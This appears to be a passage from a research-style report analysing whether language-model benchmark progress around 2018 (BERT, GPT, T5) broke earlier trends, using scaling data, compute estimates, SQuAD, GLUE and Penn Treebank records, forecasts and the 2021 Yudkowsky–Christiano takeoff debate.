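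Longer training did less for the T5 baseline. Pretraining on 1 trillion tokens, about 30 times the baseline's amount, raised GLUE from 83.3 to 84.8 and SuperGLUE from 71.4 to 73.9. Quadrupling the steps in both pretraining and fine-tuning raised the scores slightly more, to 85.3 and 74.7, so some of that gain may have come from longer fine-tuning.

Raffel and colleagues also measured the effect of their tuning. They compared the network pretrained on 1 trillion tokens with T5-Base, which has the same size and amount of pretraining but includes their other improvements. These were mainly hiding longer stretches of text, mixing labelled tasks into pretraining and fine-tuning on each GLUE and SuperGLUE task separately. The changes added 1.2 points on GLUE and 1.7 on SuperGLUE, not much less than the gains from 30 times as much training.

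### Larger networks

T5 came in five sizes, all pretrained on about 1 trillion tokens. Their leaderboard scores were:

| Weights | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 77.4 | 63.3 |
| 220 million | 82.7 | 76.2 |
| 770 million | 86.4 | 82.3 |
| 2.8 billion | 88.5 | 86.4 |
| 11 billion | 90.3 | 88.9 |

Each T5 model is between 3.5 and 3.9 times as large as the next smaller one. The gains on GLUE shrank with each increase in size, from 5.3 points to 3.7, 2.1 and 1.8. SuperGLUE scores depended much more on size. T5 with 220 million weights closed 26% of the gap between the best system at SuperGLUE's launch and human performance, and T5 with 11 billion closed 95%. On COPA, which offers two possible answers, the smallest T5 scored 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and the largest scored 94.8%.

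The smallest T5 is about half the size of GPT but scored 4.6 points higher on GLUE. It processed roughly 30 times as many tokens in training, so a smaller network could beat a larger one if it was trained for longer.

Raffel and colleagues also compared ways to use four times the computation. Training the 220-million-weight network for four times as many steps added 2.1 points on GLUE and 3.4 on SuperGLUE. Making the network four times as large added 2.6 and 6.7. Averaging the predictions of four separately trained networks, a common way to raise leaderboard scores, added 1.5 on GLUE and almost nothing on SuperGLUE.

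BERT showed the same pattern at a smaller scale. Its accuracy on MNLI was 77.9% with 3 layers, 84.4% with 12, and 86.6% with 24 wider layers. Accuracy on MRPC rose from 79.8% to 87.8% over the same range, although MRPC has only about 3,600 training examples. Devlin and colleagues thought this was the first convincing evidence that very large networks also help on very small tasks, if they are pretrained enough.

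### Did investment break its trend?

If developers suddenly began spending much more on language models, that alone could explain a jump in scores. The number of weights, the amount of training text and the computation used give a rough idea of how much they spent.

A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training a transformer at 6 × weights × tokens. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the network processes a token, and working out how to change the weights takes about twice as many again. For GPT this gives

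6 × 117 million × 32 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

In T5, a token passes through either the encoder or the decoder, so the estimate uses half of T5's weights. The rule does not apply to ELMo, which isn't a transformer.

| Model | Date | Weights | Distinct text | Tokens processed | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | early 2018 | four LSTM layers | 30 million sentences | – | – |
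| GPT | June 2018 | 117 million | 5GB | 32 billion | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| BERT Base | October 2018 | 110 million | 16GB | 43 billion | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| BERT Large | October 2018 | 340 million | 16GB | 43 billion | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 355 million | 160GB | 2.1 trillion | 4 × 10²¹ |
| T5 | October 2019 | 11 billion | 750GB | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²² |

These are rough estimates. Raffel and colleagues estimate BERT's total at about 137 billion tokens by assuming that every sequence was full length, which would triple its computation. With either figure, the computation behind the best GLUE systems grew more than a thousandfold in 16 months.

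That was much faster than the general trend. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, a figure that *The Ecological Footprint of Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2022) repeats. At that rate, computation would grow about 26-fold in 16 months. Language models seem to have been catching up with fields that already used much more computation.

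Spending on training probably grew more slowly than computation. Training GPT took about 240 GPU-days. If RoBERTa kept its early pace for all 500,000 steps, it took about 5,100 GPU-days, 21 times as many for roughly 200 times the computation. Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic let each GPU do more computation per day, though a day on a newer chip may also have cost more.

The number of weights in models began to grow much faster in 2018. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, compiled the sizes of 238 notable systems for Epoch, an organisation that tracks trends in AI. Before 2018 the typical size doubled about every 39 months. From 2018 to 2022 it doubled about every 4 months, or every 8 months if models with more than 70 billion weights are excluded. GPT-3, in 2020, was ten times as large as any earlier language model.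 Individual models scatter widely around the trend lines, and the researchers treat one word-embedding system from 2014, with about 10 billion weights, as an outlier.

Villalobos and colleagues point out that earlier analyses found an acceleration in training compute around 2015, three years before the one in the number of weights. They suggest that research shifted towards language models, which have many weights for the compute they use. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), based on 123 systems, calls the growth of compute "astonishingly regular", although it divides that growth into three eras. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) warns that the number of weights is a poor guide to the hardware a network needs. The acceleration in weights is therefore weaker evidence of an acceleration in compute than it looks.

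Increased computation explains the scores of 2019 better than those of 2018. On the eight GLUE tasks other than WNLI, GPT averaged 75.1, BERT Base 79.6 and BERT Large 82.1. BERT Base took only slightly more computation than GPT, so 4.5 points of BERT Large's 7-point lead over GPT came with little extra computation. RoBERTa then took about 50 times as much computation as BERT Large, and T5 took several times as much as RoBERTa.

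### Why the contributions can't be added up

It is tempting to divide the rise into shares, with so many points for pretraining and so many for scale. But the value of each depends on the other. Raffel and colleagues ran their test without pretraining at only one size. Suppose that a network four times as large, trained from scratch, would also have scored 66.2, because it would only have memorised the small training sets more easily. There are then two ways to get from 66.2 to the 85.9 of the large pretrained network:

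- Pretraining first adds 17.1 points, and the larger size then adds 2.6.
- The larger size first adds nothing, and pretraining then adds 19.7.

Both divisions add up to 19.7 points, but scale accounts for 2.6 of them in one and none in the other. The experiments can't show which is right, because there is no single correct division when the effects interact.

Earlier results suggest that the benefit of scale depends on fine-tuning. When researchers kept pretrained networks frozen, larger ones helped inconsistently. In one case, widening the network's vectors from 200 to 600 numbers helped, but widening them further to 1,000 did not. Devlin and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning lets even a tiny dataset benefit from a large network, because almost all the weights start from useful values.

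Pretraining also made large models easier to justify financially, because developers could spread the cost of one network over many tasks instead of training a new one from scratch for each. Few groups would have paid to train 340 million weights for MRPC's 3,600 sentence pairs alone. Some of the investment in 2019 therefore resulted from the methods of 2018, and treating it as a separate cause would give pretraining too little credit.

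It is also hard to tell how much tuning contributed. Raffel and colleagues changed one part at a time because testing every combination would have taken too much computing, and they acknowledge that a pretraining task might work best at a size they didn't try. They think their improvements other than scale helped the larger T5 models too, but they measured the effect only at 220 million weights.

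## Do benchmarks older than BERT show a jump?

GLUE appeared in April 2018, only six months before BERT, so it has almost no scores from before the shift to self-supervised pretraining. The only earlier top scores are 70.0 for the best launch system and 72.8 for GPT in June, a trend of 1.4 points a month. At that rate, the rise from GPT to BERT's 80.5 would have taken 5.5 months. It took four, which puts BERT about six weeks ahead of the trend. This figure means little, because GPT was part of the same shift as BERT. A better answer needs benchmarks with several years of scores from before 2018, and a rule for how large a rise must be to count as a jump.

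### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, worked out such a rule for the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes three main steps:

1. Collect the best known result at each date.
2. Choose a stretch of earlier records that follows a straight or exponential line, and calculate the average yearly gain between its first and last points.
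3. Divide the new gain by that yearly rate, then subtract the time that actually passed.

As a formula:

jump in years = (new score − last score) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last score

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now stands at 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it is at least 10 years and "large" if it is at least 100.

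The method needs at least two earlier points, and it ignores the first point on any new measure. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* illustrates why with a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number of these scooters in the world rose from zero to one. That counts as infinitely many years of progress, but we learn nothing about scooters from it. GLUE's launch scores are also first points on a new measure.

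The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the example of the Great Eastern, a 19th-century steamship about five times as heavy as any ship before it. If ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially, it was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the sizes of earlier warships fit a steeper curve better, and on that curve it was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Grace therefore calls a jump "robust" only if it lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend, which is a matter of judgement.

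AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate in 20 of the 38 trends it studied. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share among all technologies is probably lower. They found none in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018.

The closest precedent for BERT is AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, whereas every team in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that the jump equalled three years of progress at the previous rate when measured by the raw error rate, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal. These estimates rest on only two years of earlier results, and all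 three are below ten years.

### SQuAD from 2016 to 2021

SQuAD 1.1, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, has the most detailed score history of any benchmark from this period. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) started it in June 2016 with a logistic regression model that scored an F1 of 51.0. Stanford's leaderboard gives the date of each later submission, its exact match score, which counts only answers identical to one that the annotators gave, and its F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The table lists some of the records.

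| Date | System | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2016 | Match-LSTM | 60.5 | 70.7 |
| 1 November 2016 | Dynamic Coattention Networks | 71.6 | 80.4 |
| 9 March 2017 | ReasoNet | 75.0 | 82.6 |
| 25 July 2017 | Interactive AoA Reader | 77.8 | 85.3 |
| 17 November 2017 | BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 81.0 | 87.4 |
| 3 January 2018 | r-net+ | 82.7 | 88.5 |
| 11 July 2018 | QANet | 84.5 | 90.5 |
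| 26 September 2018 | nlnet | 86.0 | 91.7 |
| 5 October 2018 | BERT | 87.4 | 93.2 |
| 21 May 2019 | XLNet | 89.9 | 95.1 |
| 10 April 2020 | LUKE | 90.2 | 95.4 |
| 24 July 2021 | ANNA | 90.6 | 95.7 |
| | *Humans* | *82.3* | *91.2* |

F1 rose fastest at the start, gaining 29 points in the five months after launch as neural networks replaced logistic regression. In November 2016, *NewsQA*, the paper that introduced a rival dataset, cited this pace as a reason to build harder tests. But the rise followed a single launch score, so there was no earlier trend to compare it with.

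Systems also passed the human baseline before BERT. Microsoft's r-net+ beat the human exact-match score on 3 January 2018, and Alibaba's SLQA+ did so two days later. Claims that computers could read as well as people soon followed. On F1, both systems were still more than 2.5 points below the human score. Microsoft's nlnet closed that gap on 26 September, nine days before BERT. These dates depend on a debatable human baseline. Rajpurkar and colleagues first gave human F1 as 86.8, and a system with ELMo passed that figure in November 2017.

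After the early rush, the F1 record rose in an almost straight line, by 11.3 points between 1 November 2016 and 26 September 2018. This is 5.9 points a year, and a year into the period the record was within 0.2 points of the line. BERT then added 1.48 points:

1.48 / 5.94 = 0.25 years, or 91 days.

BERT's record came nine days after the previous one and put the record 82 days ahead of its earlier trend. The next record, by XLNet, was worth 118 days of progress but took 228 days to arrive. By May 2019, the record was about a month behind the pre-BERT trend.

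The result could depend on whether the trend includes the ELMo system of November 2017, which already used contextual embeddings. If the trend stops at the last record before that system, set on 17 October 2017, the rate is 6.3 points a year and BERT was about a month ahead of the trend.

Many of these records come from ensembles, so they partly reflect how much computation a team was willing to use. Among single models, BERT scored 91.8 and the best earlier one scored 90.1, a gain equal to about two months of progress.

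### What happens near the ceiling

Raw scores probably understate late progress. Cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, but both add one point. srconstantin (2017, *more on progress in image recognition*) first described image recognition as slowing down, then changed their mind because accuracy has to flatten as it nears 100%, however fast a system improves. They suggested measuring the negative logarithm of the error rate, which rises by the same amount each time the error halves.

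SQuAD shows how much the choice matters. Treating the points missing from 100 as the error, it was 19.6 in November 2016, 8.3 just before BERT and 6.8 with BERT. The error was falling by about 36% a year, so BERT's reduction was worth

ln(8.32 / 6.84) / 0.451 = 0.43 years, or 159 days,

which makes the jump 150 days. This table repeats the calculation with two other scales. The log-odds of a score is the logarithm of the score divided by the error. All the figures use the rate from before BERT, and a minus sign means that the record came later than the trend predicted.

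| Scale | BERT, October 2018 | XLNet, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.7 months | −3.6 months |
| log-odds of F1 | 4.6 months | 0.6 months |
| logarithm of the error | 4.9 months | 1.3 months |
| 1 / error | 8.3 months | 11.3 months |

On the last scale, the two steps together amounted to more than a year and a half of extra progress, but on raw F1 they left the record slightly behind the earlier trend. Whether progress on SQuAD sped up after 2018 therefore depends on the scale. On all four scales, the jumps are smaller than AlexNet's.

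The ten-year threshold also doesn't suit a benchmark like SQuAD, where the earlier trend was steep and scores were already close to the maximum. Going from 91.7 to a perfect score would have equaled only 1.4 years of progress at the earlier rate, so no system could have produced a substantial jump in raw F1. On the logarithmic scale, a ten-year jump would have required an error of about 0.09 points, which no system could reach on a test with debatable answers. SQuAD can still show that BERT arrived a few months early.

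In mid-2018 Stanford released a harder version, SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer. The F1 record rose from 66.3 on 30 May to 77.1 on 13 September. BERT scored 83.1 on 8 November, 56 days later. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 59 days. Measured by the logarithm of the error, BERT was about a month ahead of the trend. This is weak evidence, because the earlier trend lasted only three and a half months and could not have continued for long, but it gives little sign that scores jumped when BERT appeared.

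### Four older tasks

SQuAD was two years old when BERT appeared. Other datasets are older but have fewer records. Researchers had been using CoNLL-2003, a named-entity dataset, for 15 years. OntoNotes tests coreference, and SNLI tests entailment. SST-2, the film-review task in GLUE, began in 2013 as part of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

This table lists records by single systems. The years in the last two columns are approximate because they depend on when each paper came out.

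| Benchmark | Earlier records | Earlier gain per year | Best in 2018 | Best in 2019 | Jump in 2018 | Jump in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 88.8 (2003), 90.9 (2009), 91.9 (2017) | 0.2 | 93.1 | 93.5 | 4 years | 1 year |
| OntoNotes | 63.4 (2015), 65.7 (2016), 67.2 (2017) | 1.9 | 73.0 | 79.6 | 2 years | 2 years |
| SNLI | 78.2 (2015), 88.6 (2017) | 5.2 | 89.9 | 91.9 | none | none |
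| SST-2 | 85.4 (2013), 88.1 (2014), 93.2 (2017) | 1.9 | 94.9 | 97.5 | under 3 months | under 6 months |

The named-entity task has the largest jump measured in years and the smallest measured in points. Its record had risen by about 3 points in 14 years, so the latest gain of 1.2 points, which took a little over a year, equals about five years of progress at the earlier rate. If the earlier trend starts in 2009 instead of 2003, the rate is lower and the jump is nearly eight years, close to the ten-year threshold. The gain came from a character-level language model from Zalando Research, whose frozen vectors feed a separate task model, much as ELMo's do. BERT came out two months later and scored slightly lower, at 92.8. On this task, contextual embeddings broke the earlier trend, and fine-tuning a whole network didn't improve on them at first.

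Coreference followed a different pattern. Peters and colleagues raised the record from 67.2 to 70.4 by adding ELMo, and a stronger model with ELMo reached 73.0 a few months later. In 2019, SpanBERT, a version of BERT that learns to predict whole hidden phrases, reached 79.6. Neither year's gain is a large jump on its own, but the record rose by 12.4 points in two years, more than three times the earlier rate. AI Impacts treats such a sequence as a new, faster trend after two jumps in a row. Grace found the same in some of her cases, such as the Egyptian pyramids, where the first jump began a period of faster growth.

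Sentiment scores stayed almost exactly on trend. BERT's gain of 1.7 points on SST-2 equaled about 11 months of earlier progress and came about 10 months after the previous record. T5 added another 2.6 points a year later, slightly more than the earlier rate predicted. If progress were measured by the logarithm of the error, the jumps would equal more months of earlier progress, because T5 more than halved BERT's error.

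SNLI shows how unstable these estimates can be. Scores rose by about 10 points between 2015 and 2017. At that rate, GPT's 89.9 in 2018 was below trend, so the estimated jump is negative. But progress had almost stopped by then, with ELMo adding only 0.1 points to the best single-model score. If that flat stretch is the trend, at about 0.1 points a year, GPT's 1.2-point gain equals about 12 years of progress. The estimate isn't robust in Grace's sense, because the earlier scores don't establish a clear enough trend for any new score to break.

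### A GLUE trend reconstructed from older encoders

The older sentence encoders that GLUE's creators tested offer a rough substitute for the missing record. Wang and colleagues scored five of them, each with only a small classifier trained on top. If each encoder stands for the year in which it came out, the scores form an approximate trend:

| Year | Encoder | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | average of GloVe word vectors | 58.9 |
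| 2015 | Skip-Thought | 61.3 |
| 2017 | DisSent | 62.0 |
| 2017 | InferSent | 63.9 |
| 2018 | GenSen | 66.2 |

DisSent learns from the way words such as "because" connect clauses, and GenSen combines labelled and unlabelled training data. From 2014 to 2018 the score rose by 7.3 points, or 1.8 a year. BERT scored 14.3 points more than GenSen, about half a year later:

14.3 / 1.83 − 0.5 = 7.3 years.

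That jump is about as large as the higher estimate for the named-entity task, and still below ten years. It shrinks if the earlier trend includes the other GLUE scores from 2018. The table also gives the jump in the logarithm of 100 minus the score.

| Last score before BERT | Gain per year since 2014 | Jump on the raw score | Jump on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenSen, 66.2 | 1.8 | 7.3 years | 10.8 years |
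| best launch system, with ELMo, 70.0 | 2.8 | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| GPT, 72.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |

Only one of the six estimates exceeds ten years. It uses the weakest earlier system and a logarithmic scale, which is hard to justify for GLUE because its average mixes percentages with correlations. More importantly, the encoders are a poor guide to what researchers could do in each year.

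The main reason is that, in tasks with two sentences, the encoders turn each sentence into a vector separately, so the classifier can't compare individual words. Wang and colleagues point out that aligning words across sentences was already essential to the best results in translation, question answering and entailment. BERT processes both sentences together, so part of its lead comes from removing a restriction that systems from 2016 had already dropped.

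Another weakness of the comparison with GenSen is that Wang and colleagues deliberately used the same settings for every task. They warn that even the networks they trained directly on the tasks "do not generally represent the state of the art". Devlin and colleagues collected the best results from before GPT on eight tasks, including some from systems built for a single task. BERT Large's average score on these tasks was 8.1 points higher. At the rate the encoders had been improving, that lead equals about four years of progress, roughly half of what the comparison with GenSen suggests.

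Using averaged GloVe vectors as the starting point for 2014 is also doubtful. Averaging was a simple baseline that nobody at the time would have called the best available method. Wang and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on the GLUE tasks, using the same GloVe vectors and no other pretraining, and it scored 63.9, the same as InferSent. Some of its design dates from 2017, but its components existed in 2014. If 63.9 is the starting score for 2014, the encoders improved by only 0.6 points a year, and the jump from GenSen to BERT equals 24 years of progress at that rate. With so few data points, the choice of the first one can triple the result.

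### Which tasks left the trend

The jump was very uneven across the nine tasks. This table compares the GloVe average, the best of the five encoders and BERT Large on eight of them. It omits WNLI, where all these systems have the same score. The fifth column shows how many years the encoders would have needed, at their earlier rate of improvement, to gain as much as BERT's lead. The last column gives BERT's gain over the best pre-GPT result that Devlin and colleagues found, using one metric per task.

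| Task | GloVe average, 2014 | Best encoder by 2018 | BERT | BERT's lead in years | Gain over best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (acceptable English) | 0.0 | 7.7 | 60.5 | 27 | 25.5 |
| QNLI (question and answer) | 72.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 9 | 10.4 |
| RTE (entailment) | 54.1 | 59.2 | 70.1 | 9 | 8.4 |
| QQP (Quora questions) | 65.3 | 71.4 | 80.7 | 6 | 6.0 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 56.2 | 71.4 | 86.3 | 4 | 6.0 |
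| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 60.0 | 79.3 | 87.1 | 2 | 5.5 |
| MRPC (news paraphrases) | 77.5 | 79.8 | 87.4 | 13 | 3.3 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 80.0 | 85.1 | 94.9 | 8 | 1.7 |

CoLA shows the clearest jump by either measure. The 27-year figure is exaggerated, because the fixed encoders could barely do the task. But the best earlier system, a network with ELMo vectors, scored 35.0, and BERT's gain of 25.5 points within a year would stand out against almost any plausible trend. BERT probably learned much of what the task needs in pretraining, which would be hard to learn from CoLA's 8,500 labelled sentences alone.

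QNLI and RTE come next. Both test whether one text supports another, as MNLI does, but MNLI has 393,000 training examples and RTE has 2,500. Earlier systems could learn a good deal about entailment from MNLI's labels alone, which left less for pretraining to add. A shortage of labels doesn't explain all the differences in gains, though, since QNLI has more than 100,000 examples and its score rose more than RTE's, while MRPC has only 3,700 and its score rose little over the best earlier system's.

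The two measures disagree most on MRPC and SST-2. At the encoders' rate of improvement, BERT's lead equalled 13 years of progress on MRPC and 8 on SST-2, but specialised systems had already covered most of that distance. On SST-2, even averaging GloVe vectors classified 80% of the reviews correctly, since single words such as "dreadful" often determine the answer. The best system before GPT got 93.2%, which left less than 7 points to gain, so BERT could hardly have broken the trend there.

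## Was progress smoother when measured by word prediction?

On the older task benchmarks, estimates of the 2018 jump ranged from no jump at all to more than a decade's worth of progress. Few of those tasks had a long record, and their scores flattened as they neared 100. Word prediction had a longer and more regular record. For years before GPT, researchers had tested how well language models predict the next word of the same fixed texts.

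### Perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next. The test uses only the probability of the word that did come next. Suppose a text has four words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The base-2 logarithms turn these into 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, an average of 2 bits per word. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of that average:

perplexity = 2ᵇ, where b = −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

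Here N is the number of words in the text, and wᵢ is the word at position i. The model in the example has a perplexity of 4, so it did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower is better, and perplexity rises sharply when the model gives a very low probability to the word that actually appears. If the last word had received a probability of 1/1,024, it would have contributed 10 bits, and the perplexity would have been 16.

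Halving the perplexity always lowers the cross-entropy by one bit per word, whether perplexity falls from 140 to 70 or from 40 to 20. A steady trend in bits can therefore look like a slowdown in perplexity.

Perplexity has no accepted human baseline, so it can't show when machines overtook people. The human score of 12 sometimes given in discussions of GPT-3 is for a different text from the one on which GPT-3 scored 20.5. The researchers who derived the human score extrapolated from another measure and called the result unreliable. When people tried to predict the next token of ordinary web text, they did worse than a transformer about the size of GPT.

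### The Penn Treebank record

The most widely used text was a set of *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank, with about 930,000 words for training and 82,000 for testing. The standard version has no capitals or punctuation, limits the vocabulary to 10,000 words and replaces all rarer words with one placeholder.

| Date | Model | Perplexity | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5-gram model | 141.2 | 7.14 |
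| 2012 | recurrent network | 124.7 | 6.96 |
| September 2014 | large LSTM | 78.4 | 6.29 |
| November 2016 | recurrent network designed by automated search | 62.4 | 5.96 |
| August 2017 | AWD-LSTM | 57.3 | 5.84 |
| November 2017 | LSTM with a mixture of output layers | 47.7 | 5.58 |
| September 2018 | the same with improved word vectors | 46.5 | 5.54 |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 35.8 | 5.16 |
| April 2019 | BERT, adapted to predict the next word | 31.3 | 4.97 |
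| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 20.5 | 4.36 |

A 5-gram model predicts the next word from counts of how often each word followed the previous four. AWD-LSTM is the network Howard and Ruder used for ULMFiT.

From September 2014 to September 2018 the record improved by 0.75 bits, or 0.19 a year. GPT-2 then gained 0.38 bits in five months. By the years-of-progress measure, that put it about 1.6 years ahead of the trend. GPT-3 gained another 0.80 bits in 15 months, and the size of its jump depends on where the earlier trend ends:

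| Earlier trend | Bits per year | GPT-3's jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to September 2018, before GPT-2 | 0.19 | 3.0 years |
| 2014 to GPT-2 | 0.26 | 1.9 years |
| 2014 to the adapted BERT | 0.29 | 1.0 year |

The jump shrinks to about four months on raw perplexity with GPT-2 in the trend. All these figures are below ten years, but they aren't small compared with BERT's lead of a few months on SQuAD. The Treebank record is smooth up to 2018 and steeper afterwards.

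### Why the points are not like for like

Until 2018, the record-setting systems learned only from the Treebank's training text, which has 930,000 words. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned from thousands of times more text, taken from the web, and OpenAI did not fine-tune them on the Treebank. So the earlier points measure how much a model can learn from that small text, while the later ones measure how well a general model predicts an unfamiliar kind of text.

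The larger supply of text was not enough by itself. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, and the smallest, about the size of GPT, scored 65.9 on the Treebank, worse than the 2016 network in the table. The three larger models scored 47.3, 40.3 and 35.8.

The test procedure changed too. The two record scores before GPT-2 came from dynamic evaluation, in which the model keeps adjusting its weights on the test words it has already predicted. Without it, the November 2017 model had a perplexity of 54.4. For GPT-2, OpenAI reversed some of the Treebank's odd formatting so that the text looked more like web text. OpenAI said this lowered perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points across its test sets.

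On WikiText-103, a 103-million-word collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.5, slightly ahead of the previous record of 18.3. On the One Billion Word benchmark, a large set of news sentences in shuffled order, it scored 42.2, about twice the record of 21.8. GPT-2 was ahead of the trend on the smallest of the three texts, close to it on WikiText-103, and far behind it on the largest, One Billion Word, where rival models had the most text of the right kind to learn from.

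GPT-3 has no published score on the other two texts. OpenAI left them out because much of their content was in GPT-3's training data, and kept the Treebank because it predates the modern internet.

WikiText-103 allows a fairer comparison because many teams continued to train only on its text. An LSTM with a memory of recent words scored 40.8 in December 2016, and a later recurrent model scored 29.9 in March 2018. Then Transformer-XL, a transformer that can use longer passages, scored 18.3 in January 2019. This gain of 0.71 bits took less than ten months. At the earlier rate it would have taken two years, so Transformer-XL came a little over a year earlier than that rate predicted. But the rate is based on only two earlier results.

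After that, progress on WikiText-103 slowed. According to Metaculus' 2021 question on WikiText-103, the best score without extra training data was 14.8 by 14 February 2023. The drop from 18.3 to 14.8 is an improvement of 0.31 bits in four years, about a fifth of the rate before transformers. The Treebank record kept falling quickly only because it included models trained on far more text.

Most of the systems behind the GLUE scores do not appear in these records. BERT, RoBERTa and T5 use words on both sides of a gap, so they don't produce next-word probabilities for a whole text. The adapted BERT in the table needed extra LSTM layers and further training on the Treebank. Perplexity can track progress fairly directly across the GPT models, but it provides little evidence about the step from ELMo to BERT.

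### What forecasters expected

Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, opened the question *Best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019* (2019) on 19 January, four weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-2. The 33 forecasters had a median of 39.6, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 35.5 to 44.3. Metaculus resolved the question at 50.1, so the forecasters had apparently expected far too much progress.

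The result of 50.1 is odd, because the record was already 46.5 when the question opened. Metaculus must have excluded dynamic evaluation as well as models trained on outside text. The Mogrifier LSTM, a 2019 recurrent network, scored 50.1 without dynamic evaluation and 44.8 with it. If outside text had counted, the answer would have been 31.3, and the forecasters would have expected too little progress. A participant in the 2021 discussion of AI progress attributed most of the miss to how the question had been made measurable, citing a post-mortem by the AI researcher Daniel Filan.

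Later forecasts of this kind came closer. The median forecast for the WikiText-103 question was 15.5, and the result was 14.8. For Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art language modelling performance on One Billion Word be* (2021), forecasters expected 21.4 a year ahead, and the result was 20.25. They were slightly too pessimistic both times, by less than 0.1 bits. Prieto (2023) analysed a larger set of Metaculus forecasts on AI, commissioned by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, of which 69 had a clear result. He found no overall tendency to expect too much or too little, although categories of question differed.

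### Smooth curves in computation

A plot of perplexity against date mixes the effects of new methods with those of larger models, more text and more computation. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers of many sizes and plotted their loss against model size, text and computation instead. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, which is the same as bits per word except that it uses natural logarithms and counts tokens. It fell as a power law in each of the three quantities, provided the other two were not limiting performance.

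OpenAI found that the pattern continued up to GPT-3. The fitted curve in the GPT-3 paper is

L = 2.57 · C^(−0.048),

where C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days. One such unit is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, so L = 2.57 × 0.675 = 1.73. Ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 10%. To halve it, a developer would need about 1.9 million times the computation.

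A curve like this can be smooth even when progress over time is not, because the loss depends on the scale developers choose, and OpenAI made GPT-3 117 times as large as GPT-2 in one step. The exponent also applies to only one type of network. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs matched transformers on words early in a passage but did worse on later ones, so a new architecture can change the curve.

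### The argument of 2021

In September 2021 two writers on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, debated whether very powerful AI would arrive gradually or suddenly. They published the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), and the dispute over GPT-3 and the Treebank took place in the comments beneath it.

Christiano expected AI with large effects to come before any AI with enormous ones. Yudkowsky replied that one can nearly always find an underlying quantity that changed smoothly, but that this doesn't make the effects smooth. He argued that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contained few new ideas relative to earlier AI but still broke the trend in playing strength. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his point with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every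 year. Tripling from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while tripling from 66 to 200 transforms society.

Yudkowsky also asked whether graphs of loss against model size would jump if one added transformers to them. Christiano answered "not really", though he conceded that he had only one such graph in mind. He said that transformers helped significantly, but not hugely compared with continuing to make models bigger. The WikiText-103 record fits that answer fairly well. There is a visible lead of about a year, but it is smaller than the lead GPT-3 later gained on the Treebank through scale and web text, at least if the earlier trend stops before GPT-2.

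In the comments, one participant, probably Matthew Barnett, posted a graph of the Treebank record and estimated that GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of the trend, which he didn't find very impressive. Barnett had opened a related forecasting question two months earlier. The scores above give the same estimate if the trend includes GPT-2 or the adapted BERT, and three years if it includes neither.

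Barnett's best argument was that perplexity also tracks qualities people care about. Google had trained several versions of Meena, a chatbot, and asked people whether its replies were sensible and specific. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) reports that ratings rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. Barnett expected most measures to behave like this, and thought exceptions such as arithmetic would be harder to find.

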